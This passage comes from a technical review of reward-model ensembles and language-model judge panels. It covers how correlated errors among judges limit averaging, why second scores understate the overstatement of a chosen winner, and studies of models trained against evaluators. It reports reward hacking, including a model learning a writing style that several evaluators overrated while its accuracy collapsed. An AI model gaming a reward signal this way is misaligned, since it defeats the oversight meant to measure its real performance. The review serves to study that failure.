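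In the room that the original agents had rarely entered, the networks overestimated values in different places, so averaging reduced the overestimates. Each network's only input was an identifier for the agent's current position, which gave it little basis for extending a trend from one room to the other. Reward models built from pretrained language models have more to extend a trend from, because they can detect length or list format even in responses unlike any in their training data. A trend learned on short summaries therefore carries over to long ones.

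### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining five takes far more. Several designs reduce this compute by letting the members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with a single body and three final layers, each of which gives its own score. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reduced the overoptimization that occurred with a single score.

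Making ensemble members more separate may still be worth the extra resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of ensembles whose members differ only in the final layer with ensembles whose members have LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters spread through the network. The ensembles with adapters were more effective against reward hacking.

Weight averaging turns an ensemble of reward models into a single model. A developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point, then averages their parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this approach, known as WARM, as a way to avoid running many reward models during training.

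If the fine-tuned models are close together, a reward model's score changes almost linearly with its parameters over the distance between them. The averaged model's score is then approximately the average of the separate scores:

r(average of θ_1, …, θ_M) ≈ average of r(θ_1), …, r(θ_M)

where θ_j stands for the parameters of model j. To that approximation, weight averaging has the same floor as ordinary averaging. It also restricts the choice of members. Parameters from separate pretraining runs don't correspond to one another, so averaging them directly would produce a useless model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging and on adapters covers only fine-tuning ensembles, the kind that did less well in their experiments.

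### Judges from different model families

Another way to make an ensemble diverse is to combine reward models that different developers have already trained. Afrin and Shihab combined five, of which three were based on versions of Microsoft's small language model DeBERTa, one on Google's Gemma, and one on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. They kept a sixth, based on Meta's Llama, out of the ensembles and used its scores as a proxy for true quality.

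In the first audit, two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and an ensemble of reward models selected one. The scores are on a standardized scale.

| Model that wrote the responses | Ensemble | Effective number of judges | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | One DeBERTa judge | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | Two DeBERTa judges | 1.10 to 1.16 | 1.00 to 1.03 | 1.64 to 1.72 |
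| SmolLM2 (360 million) | Four judges from three families | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 (500 million) | One DeBERTa judge | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 (500 million) | Two DeBERTa judges | 1.09 to 1.13 | 0.87 to 1.06 | 1.44 to 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 (500 million) | Four judges from three families | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four judges were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Compared with the single judge, they reduced the overstatement in the reported values by 33% and 46%, but reduced the regret from the resulting choices by only 10% and 16%.

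The formula for the effective number gives an error correlation of 0.72 to 0.84 for the pairs of DeBERTa judges and an average of 0.52 to 0.56 for the four-judge ensembles. This suggests that judges from different families share less error, but Afrin and Shihab don't draw that conclusion because they tested no pair from different families and only one ensemble of four. The Llama model's mistakes also make every correlation look higher, because when it underrates a response, all the judges appear to overrate it.

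A second audit removed one of these problems by testing all 31 subsets of the five judges and averaging the results over all subsets of each size. A larger ensemble therefore could not look better just because it contained a better judge. The audit used SmolLM2's answers to school mathematics problems, the same ones on which the minimum and a penalized average had done about as well as the mean.

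The five-judge ensemble overstated the winner's value by 0.107 less than single judges did on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.080 to 0.139. It also selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often, a difference of between three and four of the 120 test problems. The confidence interval for this gain runs from 0.3 to 5.8 points, so the gain is probably real but may be very small.

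Two rules more elaborate than the plain mean did not select measurably better answers either. Weighting the judges by the estimated covariance of their errors was 0.8 points ahead of the plain mean, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. CARE, a statistical method meant to separate quality from influences common to all the judges, was slightly behind the plain mean, as was the best single judge, which the researchers had identified on separate data.

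The rules did differ in how much they overstated the winner's value. The best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did, and every other alternative except covariance weighting also did worse than the mean. A developer therefore has more reason to use several judges when they need a realistic estimate of the winner's value than when they only need to pick a winner.

A mathematical example in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how much correlation can cost when the task is to tell a correct response from a wrong one. If one model is right with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best combination of M equally good models is right with probability

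Φ(d × √(M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ_e)))

The expression under the square root is the effective number of estimators. If each model is right 70% of the time, averaging five models with independent errors would raise accuracy to 88%. With an error correlation of 0.5, averaging five would raise it only to 75%, and adding more models could not raise it above 77%.

Using several evaluators also failed to prevent reward hacking in a longer test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trains on evaluations by language models instead of known answers. When it acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had apparently learned a way of writing that several evaluators overrated. Best-of-32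 only selects among a model's outputs, so the model cannot learn such a habit. This may be one reason ensembles look better in tests of selection than in long training runs.

### The size of the tested models

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards.

| Experiment | Parameters of the reward models | Language model under optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 117 million to 1.3 billion | None |
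| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 220 million to 3 billion | T5 with 770 million parameters, and the smallest PaLM 2 |
| *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Afrin and Shihab, ensemble audits | Up to 7 billion | 360 million and 500 million parameters |

Larger reward models are more accurate, but if their private errors shrink faster than their shared ones, averaging will help them less than it helped the models here. The available evidence shows no clear trend with size. In the Reddit experiments, the pretraining ensemble's advantage over a single model was 3.6 points with the smallest reward models, 5.8 with the middle size and 4.7 with the largest, but the largest models were only about 14 times the size of the smallest.

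The language models being optimized were also small. In the audit of all 31 subsets, SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. A model this weak may be unable to write the responses that would exploit a shared error, so the experiments probably make ensembles look more effective than they would be with stronger models. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on hand-written reward functions, in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

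Pretraining a large model five times just to build an ensemble would be extremely expensive. A developer who wants diverse members will more likely combine existing models from several companies. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so they could be more diverse than the five copies of T5. But they are also trained on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's outputs.

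## How often language models make the same mistakes, and why

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In the most direct test of models as judges, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the task. At that level, even a large panel is only about as reliable as two or three independent judges. Other studies report higher or lower figures, largely because they measure different things. Some of the measured agreement comes from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, which make correct answers look like shared errors.

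### Agreement on wrong answers

Accurate models, like good human experts, agree partly because they are right. A measure of shared error has to exclude this kind of agreement.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with only 13% by chance, because most questions there had ten options.

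Random choice is a low baseline for how often models agree on a wrong answer, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Agreement above that baseline therefore reflects both the models' shared habits and the plausibility of particular wrong options. Averaging the models' scores does not remove the shared errors from either source.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies would pick the same wrong answer in about 60% of those cases, or about 74% if each model's accuracy were one standard deviation higher.

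Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the pair agrees no more often than accuracy explains, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. On two broad sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity rose with accuracy.

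The pattern also appears in Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The chance level depends on how agreement is measured. Two models that guess among three wrong options agree 33% of the time. If the measure is instead the share of failing models that pick the most popular wrong option, guessing gives 67% when two models fail. The 87% is therefore not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

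The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. The models averaged 75%, so a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Correlation explains most of the gap between 98% and 84.3%. Another reason the vote scored lower than the best model is that the weakest models, with scores below 60%, counted as much as the strongest.

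### Panels of judges

Most of these figures come from models answering questions rather than judging answers. The two are closely related, because a model that would give a wrong answer itself will tend to mark that answer as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. The grades understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because the judge marked them wrong wherever they were right and it was wrong.

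Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the remaining correlations ran from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

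In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between judges directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items in each of four tasks. Three of the tasks were about inference, for example deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

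| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (comparing responses) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

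To find a baseline for MNLI, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This kept every judge's error rate and the rough difficulty of the items but removed any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell to 0.06.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers hardly affected the correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

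The correlation is much higher in forecasting, but it needs a different baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. An error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

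Even forecasters who share no mistakes would have correlated errors by this measure, because their forecasts are all compared with the same unpredictable outcome. Suppose every event is a coin toss, and each forecaster says 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the noise contributes 0.01, so the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.96.

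Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, and the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084. If no one could have forecast better than the community, unpredictable outcomes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The models' remaining errors would also have a correlation of about 0.5, which is high but well below 0.77.

All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Because they all erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points.

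### When every model fails at once

Pairwise correlation determines the variance of an average, but not how often all the models are wrong together. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example of three models. The table restates the example as two possible patterns of errors on four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong, first pattern | Models that are wrong, second pattern |
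|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The variance of the average error is also the same. But in the first pattern no question is missed by all three models, while in the second all three miss question 4. A majority vote gets one question right in the first pattern and three in the second.

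Any method that outputs one of the models' own answers, such as a vote or a system that picks the best model for each question, fails when every model is wrong. Chen found 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) that all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got wrong, and five of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%) that all 18 models tested got wrong. The true rates are uncertain because there were so few joint failures, with 95% confidence intervals of 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% for programming.

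Chen also fitted a statistical model based on the normal distribution to the correlations between every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. A simple explanation is that a few problems defeat every model. If this happens with probability h, and otherwise M models err independently with probability q, then

chance that all M models are wrong = h + (1 − h) × q^M

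With h = 0.05 and q = 0.2, a single model is wrong 24% of the time, and ten models are all wrong 5% of the time. Adding more models cannot bring the second rate below 5%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide such problems, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions sampled from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models for free-text answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, according to a majority of five language-model judges. The number was 3 if one judge's approval was enough for an answer to count as correct, and 19 if all five had to approve.

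The size of a correlation depends on how it is defined. In the same mathematics results, the average correlation between errors is 0.53 if each answer counts as either right or wrong. The estimate rises to 0.78 if the correlation is between underlying continuous variables, each of which produces a wrong answer when it crosses a threshold. The 0.53 figure applies to panels that vote. When judges give graded scores, their errors may be more highly correlated than when they vote.

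### Lower correlation can come with more errors

Choosing a second judge from another family usually lowers the correlation, but it may not reduce the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance that two models are both wrong into two terms. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

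chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second comes from correlation. If two judges each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Replacing the second judge with one that has the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26 with the first would lower this to 8.2%. If the replacement instead has an error rate of 25% at the same correlation, both judges are wrong 9.5% of the time, and most of the benefit disappears.

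Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on whether claims were true or false. They read each model's judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in different-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation (0.35, compared with 0.42), but they shared errors slightly more often (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

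Individual pairs of models varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by measuring how often particular models share errors than by looking at which companies made them.

Using different models can still help when their accuracy is similar. Chen compared a group of three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model on MMLU-Pro questions. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data.

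### Pretraining data and model families

Researchers have proposed several causes of shared error, but most of the evidence is observational, so it shows which models resemble each other without isolating the cause. Spiro, for example, suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but tests none of them.

Large language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can absorb the same misconceptions. Related models make more similar mistakes than unrelated ones, as we would expect if common training material matters. Kim and colleagues found that, among models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Studies of error correlation also find a difference between model families.

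| Study and test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training text that every company uses could explain this, but so could anything else that affects all the companies. Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed make somewhat different errors, but they were all pretrained on the same text, so comparing them doesn't show how different data would affect the errors.

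Shared architecture is unlikely to be the main reason language models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues included models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

### Preference labels and human raters

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions, often with human ratings. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained this way. This suggests that later training is a source of shared error, although instruction-tuned models also differ from the others in many ways.

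Models can share errors because they learned from the same labelled examples. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with pairs of probes, training the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data instead of on the same items. The correlation between their errors fell by 0.04 for one kind of probe and did not fall for the other, so reusing the same examples accounted for little of it. But both halves came from the same datasets, so any consistent bias in the labels would have affected both probes.

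New labels would not remove a bias that most human raters share. If most people prefer confident answers, two companies that hire different raters will still both train their models to prefer confident answers. Annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample favoured responses with lists, which shows how such a preference enters the data.

Spiro offers some weak evidence that models inherit human biases. For questions resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic about largely the same subjects as the models later were (a correlation of 0.87). But this rests on only five subject categories, and for questions resolved after the launch the correlation was −0.28.

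Some biases that language models share do not come from human judgment on the task. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. In about half of those cases they wrongly chose "contradiction", although the human majority gave that label to only 16.5% of all items. Most of the human labellers therefore did not share the models' tendency to choose it. Kohli's method could not detect biases that models and people share, because it treated the human majority's label as the correct answer.

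### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Goel and colleagues found that it can pass on mistakes. They trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones across 15 language tasks, and for comparison they trained the same larger models on correct labels. On questions that the small model got wrong and the comparison model got right, the model trained on the small model's labels was wrong 28.1% of the time. Most of those errors probably came from its training labels.

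It is harder to tell how much distillation contributes to the correlation between commercial models, because companies rarely disclose all their training data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, but knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests that the models share more than ordinary web text, but their answers alone are not enough to identify what else they share.

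Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit the effect of distillation, and similarity still rose with accuracy. Copying within a company therefore can't be the whole explanation, but copying between companies remains possible.

### Questions that mislead any model

Models can also make the same mistake without any shared training if the question is misleading. The models Manrique and colleagues tested systematically missed questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, models tended to group by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

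Gorbett and colleagues think errors probably concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions, which would explain why switching to a different model family helps so little. Chen's problems that no model solves are consistent with this explanation. General difficulty seems to matter less, and a question that is easy for people can still mislead models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and in Kohli's test, items on which people disagreed to a similar degree accounted for a correlation of only 0.06.

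### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Some answers counted as shared errors are correct or defensible. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer, and researchers will count this as a shared error. If a question is ambiguous, two models may both choose a defensible reading that doesn't match the answer key.

Errors in the answer key could explain why better models seem to share more mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions on a four-option test, and the models' real mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options. Two models that know the true answer 60% of the time would then agree on about 37% of the questions marked wrong for both, close to the 33% expected by chance. Two models that know it 95% of the time would agree on about 91%, because on most of those questions both gave the correct answer. Goel and colleagues' measure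 would rise from 0.03 to 0.47.

The rise in similarity with accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, unless the answer keys are nearly perfect. Goel and colleagues' result for harder questions counts somewhat against wrong keys as the explanation, since questions with wrong keys look hard and should show much more similarity.

Other tests show that much of the shared error is real. Kohli repeated the analysis on 179 items where at least 80% of the human labellers had agreed. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.30. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and treated them as a panel. Across the three inference tasks, these panels of ten were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. The models judged the same ambiguous items, and their correlations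 were 0.33 to 0.39.

In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, noisier labels were not associated with higher correlation. With the first kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 on a curated set of simple factual statements and 0.19 on the dataset with the noisiest labels.

They also found shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. On three of the datasets, these contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that two models both accepted in their own answers were false. According to the labels, 8% to 37% were false. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and it works only if exactly one claim in each pair is true.

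Bad questions matter most for estimates of how often all models fail, because those estimates are based on few cases. All 15 models failed five of the questions on Colombian law. Two of these had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, but one referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. If six of the 17 mathematics problems that all of Chen's models failed had wrong answer keys, the rate of joint failure would fall from 5.2% to 3.3%, much closer to the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations.

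## Checking the winner: second scores, disagreement and outside evidence

Re-scoring the winner with a second estimator removes only part of the overstatement if the two estimators share some errors, as language models often do. How much remains depends on how correlated their errors are, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

### How much of the overstatement comes back

Suppose a single estimator picks the winner from N equally good options. Offsets aside, its error on the winner is the sum of the shared option error and its own private error. When both are normal, each contributes to the total in proportion to its variance. The shared error's portion of the variance is ρ_e, so

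average shared error on the winner = ρ_e × σ × m_N

A second estimator makes the same shared error as the first, plus a new private error that averages zero. Its score for the winner is therefore too high, on average, by ρ_e times the original overstatement. In the running example, that is half of 1.54, or 0.77.

If M estimators picked the winner by their average score, averaging has already reduced the private errors, so shared errors make up more of the overstatement:

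fraction that comes back = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_c²/M) = M × ρ_e / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ_e)

This is ρ_e times the effective number of estimators. For any ρ_e above zero, however small, it approaches 1 as M grows. The table gives its values for the running example.

| Estimators that picked the winner | Overstatement in their average | Overstatement by a new estimator | Fraction that comes back | Gap between the two |
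|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 50% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 83% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 91% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 99% | 0.01 |

The new estimator overstates the winner's value more when the original group is larger, because the winner's shared error is also larger. If ten judges choose an option and an eleventh checks it, the eleventh judge's score is on average only 0.10 lower than the group's. A developer could easily take this as confirmation, although the option is worth on average 1.04 less than the eleventh judge estimates. The 0.10 gap wouldn't be visible in a single decision, because the eleventh judge's private error has a standard deviation of 0.71.

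The gap measures only the private errors of the estimators that made the choice. Unless the errors are negatively correlated, the gap is a lower limit on the overstatement, and for a large group the overstatement can be much larger than the gap.

The second score is harder to interpret when the options really differ in quality. If the true values in the running example have a variance of 1, the winner picked by one estimator appears to be 2.18 better than the average option. A second estimator gives it a lead of 1.63, which is 75% as large, but the true lead is 1.09. The second score would also retain 75% of the lead if the estimators shared no errors and the true values had a variance of 1.5. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, separately pretrained reward models reproduced about three quarters of one another's gains, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the models shared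 errors.

### Asking the same model, a sibling or an independent source

The rule for one estimator also applies to other kinds of second score. If the two estimators' errors are equally large and jointly normal, the second score's overstatement is, on average, the original overstatement times the correlation between their errors. The correlation for the sibling model below is assumed for illustration.

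| Source of the second score | Correlation with the original error | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, answering identically | 1 | 1.54 |
| A sibling trained from the same pretrained model | 0.8 | 1.23 |
| Another estimator from the running example | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| A measure with unrelated errors | 0 | 0 |

Asking the same model again helps when its answers vary between runs. On Arbuzov's leaderboard, where most of a judge's error is noise that changes with each run, rescoring the winner with the same judge reduces the overstatement from 2.09 to 0.42. A different judge whose biases correlate at 0.9 with the first judge's would reduce it to 0.38. Most of the correction therefore comes from drawing new noise, and changing the judge adds little. When a jury of ten such judges picks the winner, the overstatement falls only from 1.07 to about 0.74, whether the whole jury rescores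 the winner or an eleventh judge scores it.

Developers have checked reward models against similar models since the early years of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained language models using a reward model from one half and evaluated them using a reward model from the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the evaluating model gave lower scores than the one used for training. They concluded that a reward model becomes easier to exploit as scores rise, and that larger reward models are more robust.

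They also warned that the two reward models might make the same errors. For instance, a preference shared by the human raters would appear in both halves. The divergence is therefore a lower bound on the overstatement, and close agreement early in training doesn't rule out a large shared error. The researchers described a more rigorous test, in which people compare outputs from different stages of training.

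Besides re-scoring the winner, a second judge can correct the original decision. In a cascade, one judge settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades that began with a decision model, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Across nine sets of human judgments, adding a language-model judge gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the strongest single judge, even with the best possible thresholds for passing cases on. The language models made most of their errors on the same cases as the decision models. A more expensive model also repeated the errors of a cheaper one from the same company, and using it as the second judge gained at most 1.7 points.

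### Evaluating a decision with the model that made it

The same problem affects research outside machine learning. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a better policy and reported how much the policy would improve results. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model of the same form as the one that chose the policy, and 35 used exactly the same model. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the effect of choosing the best policy.

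Many of the papers defended their estimates by showing that the model accurately predicted new data. Four used one model to choose the policy and another, trained on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues give a simple example in which neither method protects the estimate. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 100%. Its benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 units as the strength goes from 0 to 99%, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

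With unlimited data, the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 at full strength, so the analyst recommends full strength, but the true benefit there is zero. The line's typical error across all strengths is only about 6 units, because it is badly wrong in just a small part of the range. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the forecast. The error at full strength is a shared option error of 99.5, caused by choosing a straight line rather than by chance.

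A more flexible model can have the same problem if the data contain few examples of some choices. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and the rest to city A, and their job prospects depend only on their education. The data barely show whether education matters everywhere or only in city B. Ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small, divides the effect about equally between the two explanations. The best assignment under the fitted model then sends educated refugees to B and the others to A, but the predicted gain doesn't exist. Models fitted to separate samples predict nearly the same gain, because the method divides the effect the same way each time.

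Bastani and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulation based on a real program that uses predicted employment to assign refugees to 43 locations. They made each refugee's chance of employment the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others. With boosted decision trees, the method used in one of the original studies, the assignments raised the model's predicted employment by around 60%. Published studies had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

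They then evaluated the assignments with 250 sibling models, each trained on a random resample of the same data. For boosted trees, this reduced the false gain but left it large. For a penalized logistic regression, the false gain was at least as large with the siblings as with the original model. For a kind of random forest, the siblings removed most of the false gain, but not in some other versions of the simulation. These results show that the method would produce large estimated gains whether or not the gains were real, so the published gains could still be real. One of the original teams has since begun to estimate the gains without a model, and its preliminary results look promising.

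Inverse probability weighting offered a fully independent check in the simulation. It uses only refugees who had already been assigned by chance to the location the new policy recommends, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was unlikely. It needs no model of what would have happened elsewhere, so its errors are unrelated to the model's and its estimate is right on average. But the estimate is very noisy. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would be in the recommended place. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error would be at least ten percentage points, so even a real gain of 60%, or 20 points, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

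Evaluating the winner on separate data works much better when the errors come only from random sampling. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies online experiments in which a company shows different versions of a page to random visitors. One correction is cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another. The errors in the two parts are independent (ρ_e = 0), so the overstatement does not carry over to the second estimate. In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value except when one version was much better than the other. An error that affects both parts would remain, such as one caused by running the whole experiment in a holiday week.

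Cross-fitting improves the estimate but not necessarily the choice. Berman and colleagues found that simply picking the version with the highest average in all the data was best for reducing regret, since holding data back makes the choice noisier. Both quantities appear in an identity:

overstatement = (winner's estimate − best option's true value) + regret

The original work on the optimizer's curse includes an example with three options worth −1, 0 and 1. The overstatement is 0.54 and the regret is about 0.3, so the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value by only about 0.24. A company that compares the winning estimate with the best result it could have had would underestimate how disappointing its choice will be.

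### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

More scores from the same group do not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Take any function h(i) that assigns a number to each option and averages zero over the options. Add h(i) to the true value of every option and subtract it from the shared option error:

(v_i + h(i)) + b_j + (a_i − h(i)) + c_ij = v_i + b_j + a_i + c_ij

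Every estimator's score is the same as before, so we can't work out from the scores alone which set of true values is right, however many estimators and options there are.

In the earlier example with two judges, the long answer led the short one by 0.8 points on average. The answers may be equally good, with both judges giving 0.8 points too many for length, or the long answer may really be 0.8 points better, with no error shared by the judges. The scores are the same in both cases, but choosing the long answer gains 0.8 points only in the second.

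Disagreement among judges therefore says nothing about their shared errors. If disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, then, offsets aside,

expected disagreement = σ_c² × (M − 1)/M

The variance of the shared errors, σ_a², doesn't appear. The table compares four panels of five judges who choose among ten equally good options.

| Panel | σ_a² | σ_c² | Disagreement | Overstatement |
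|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
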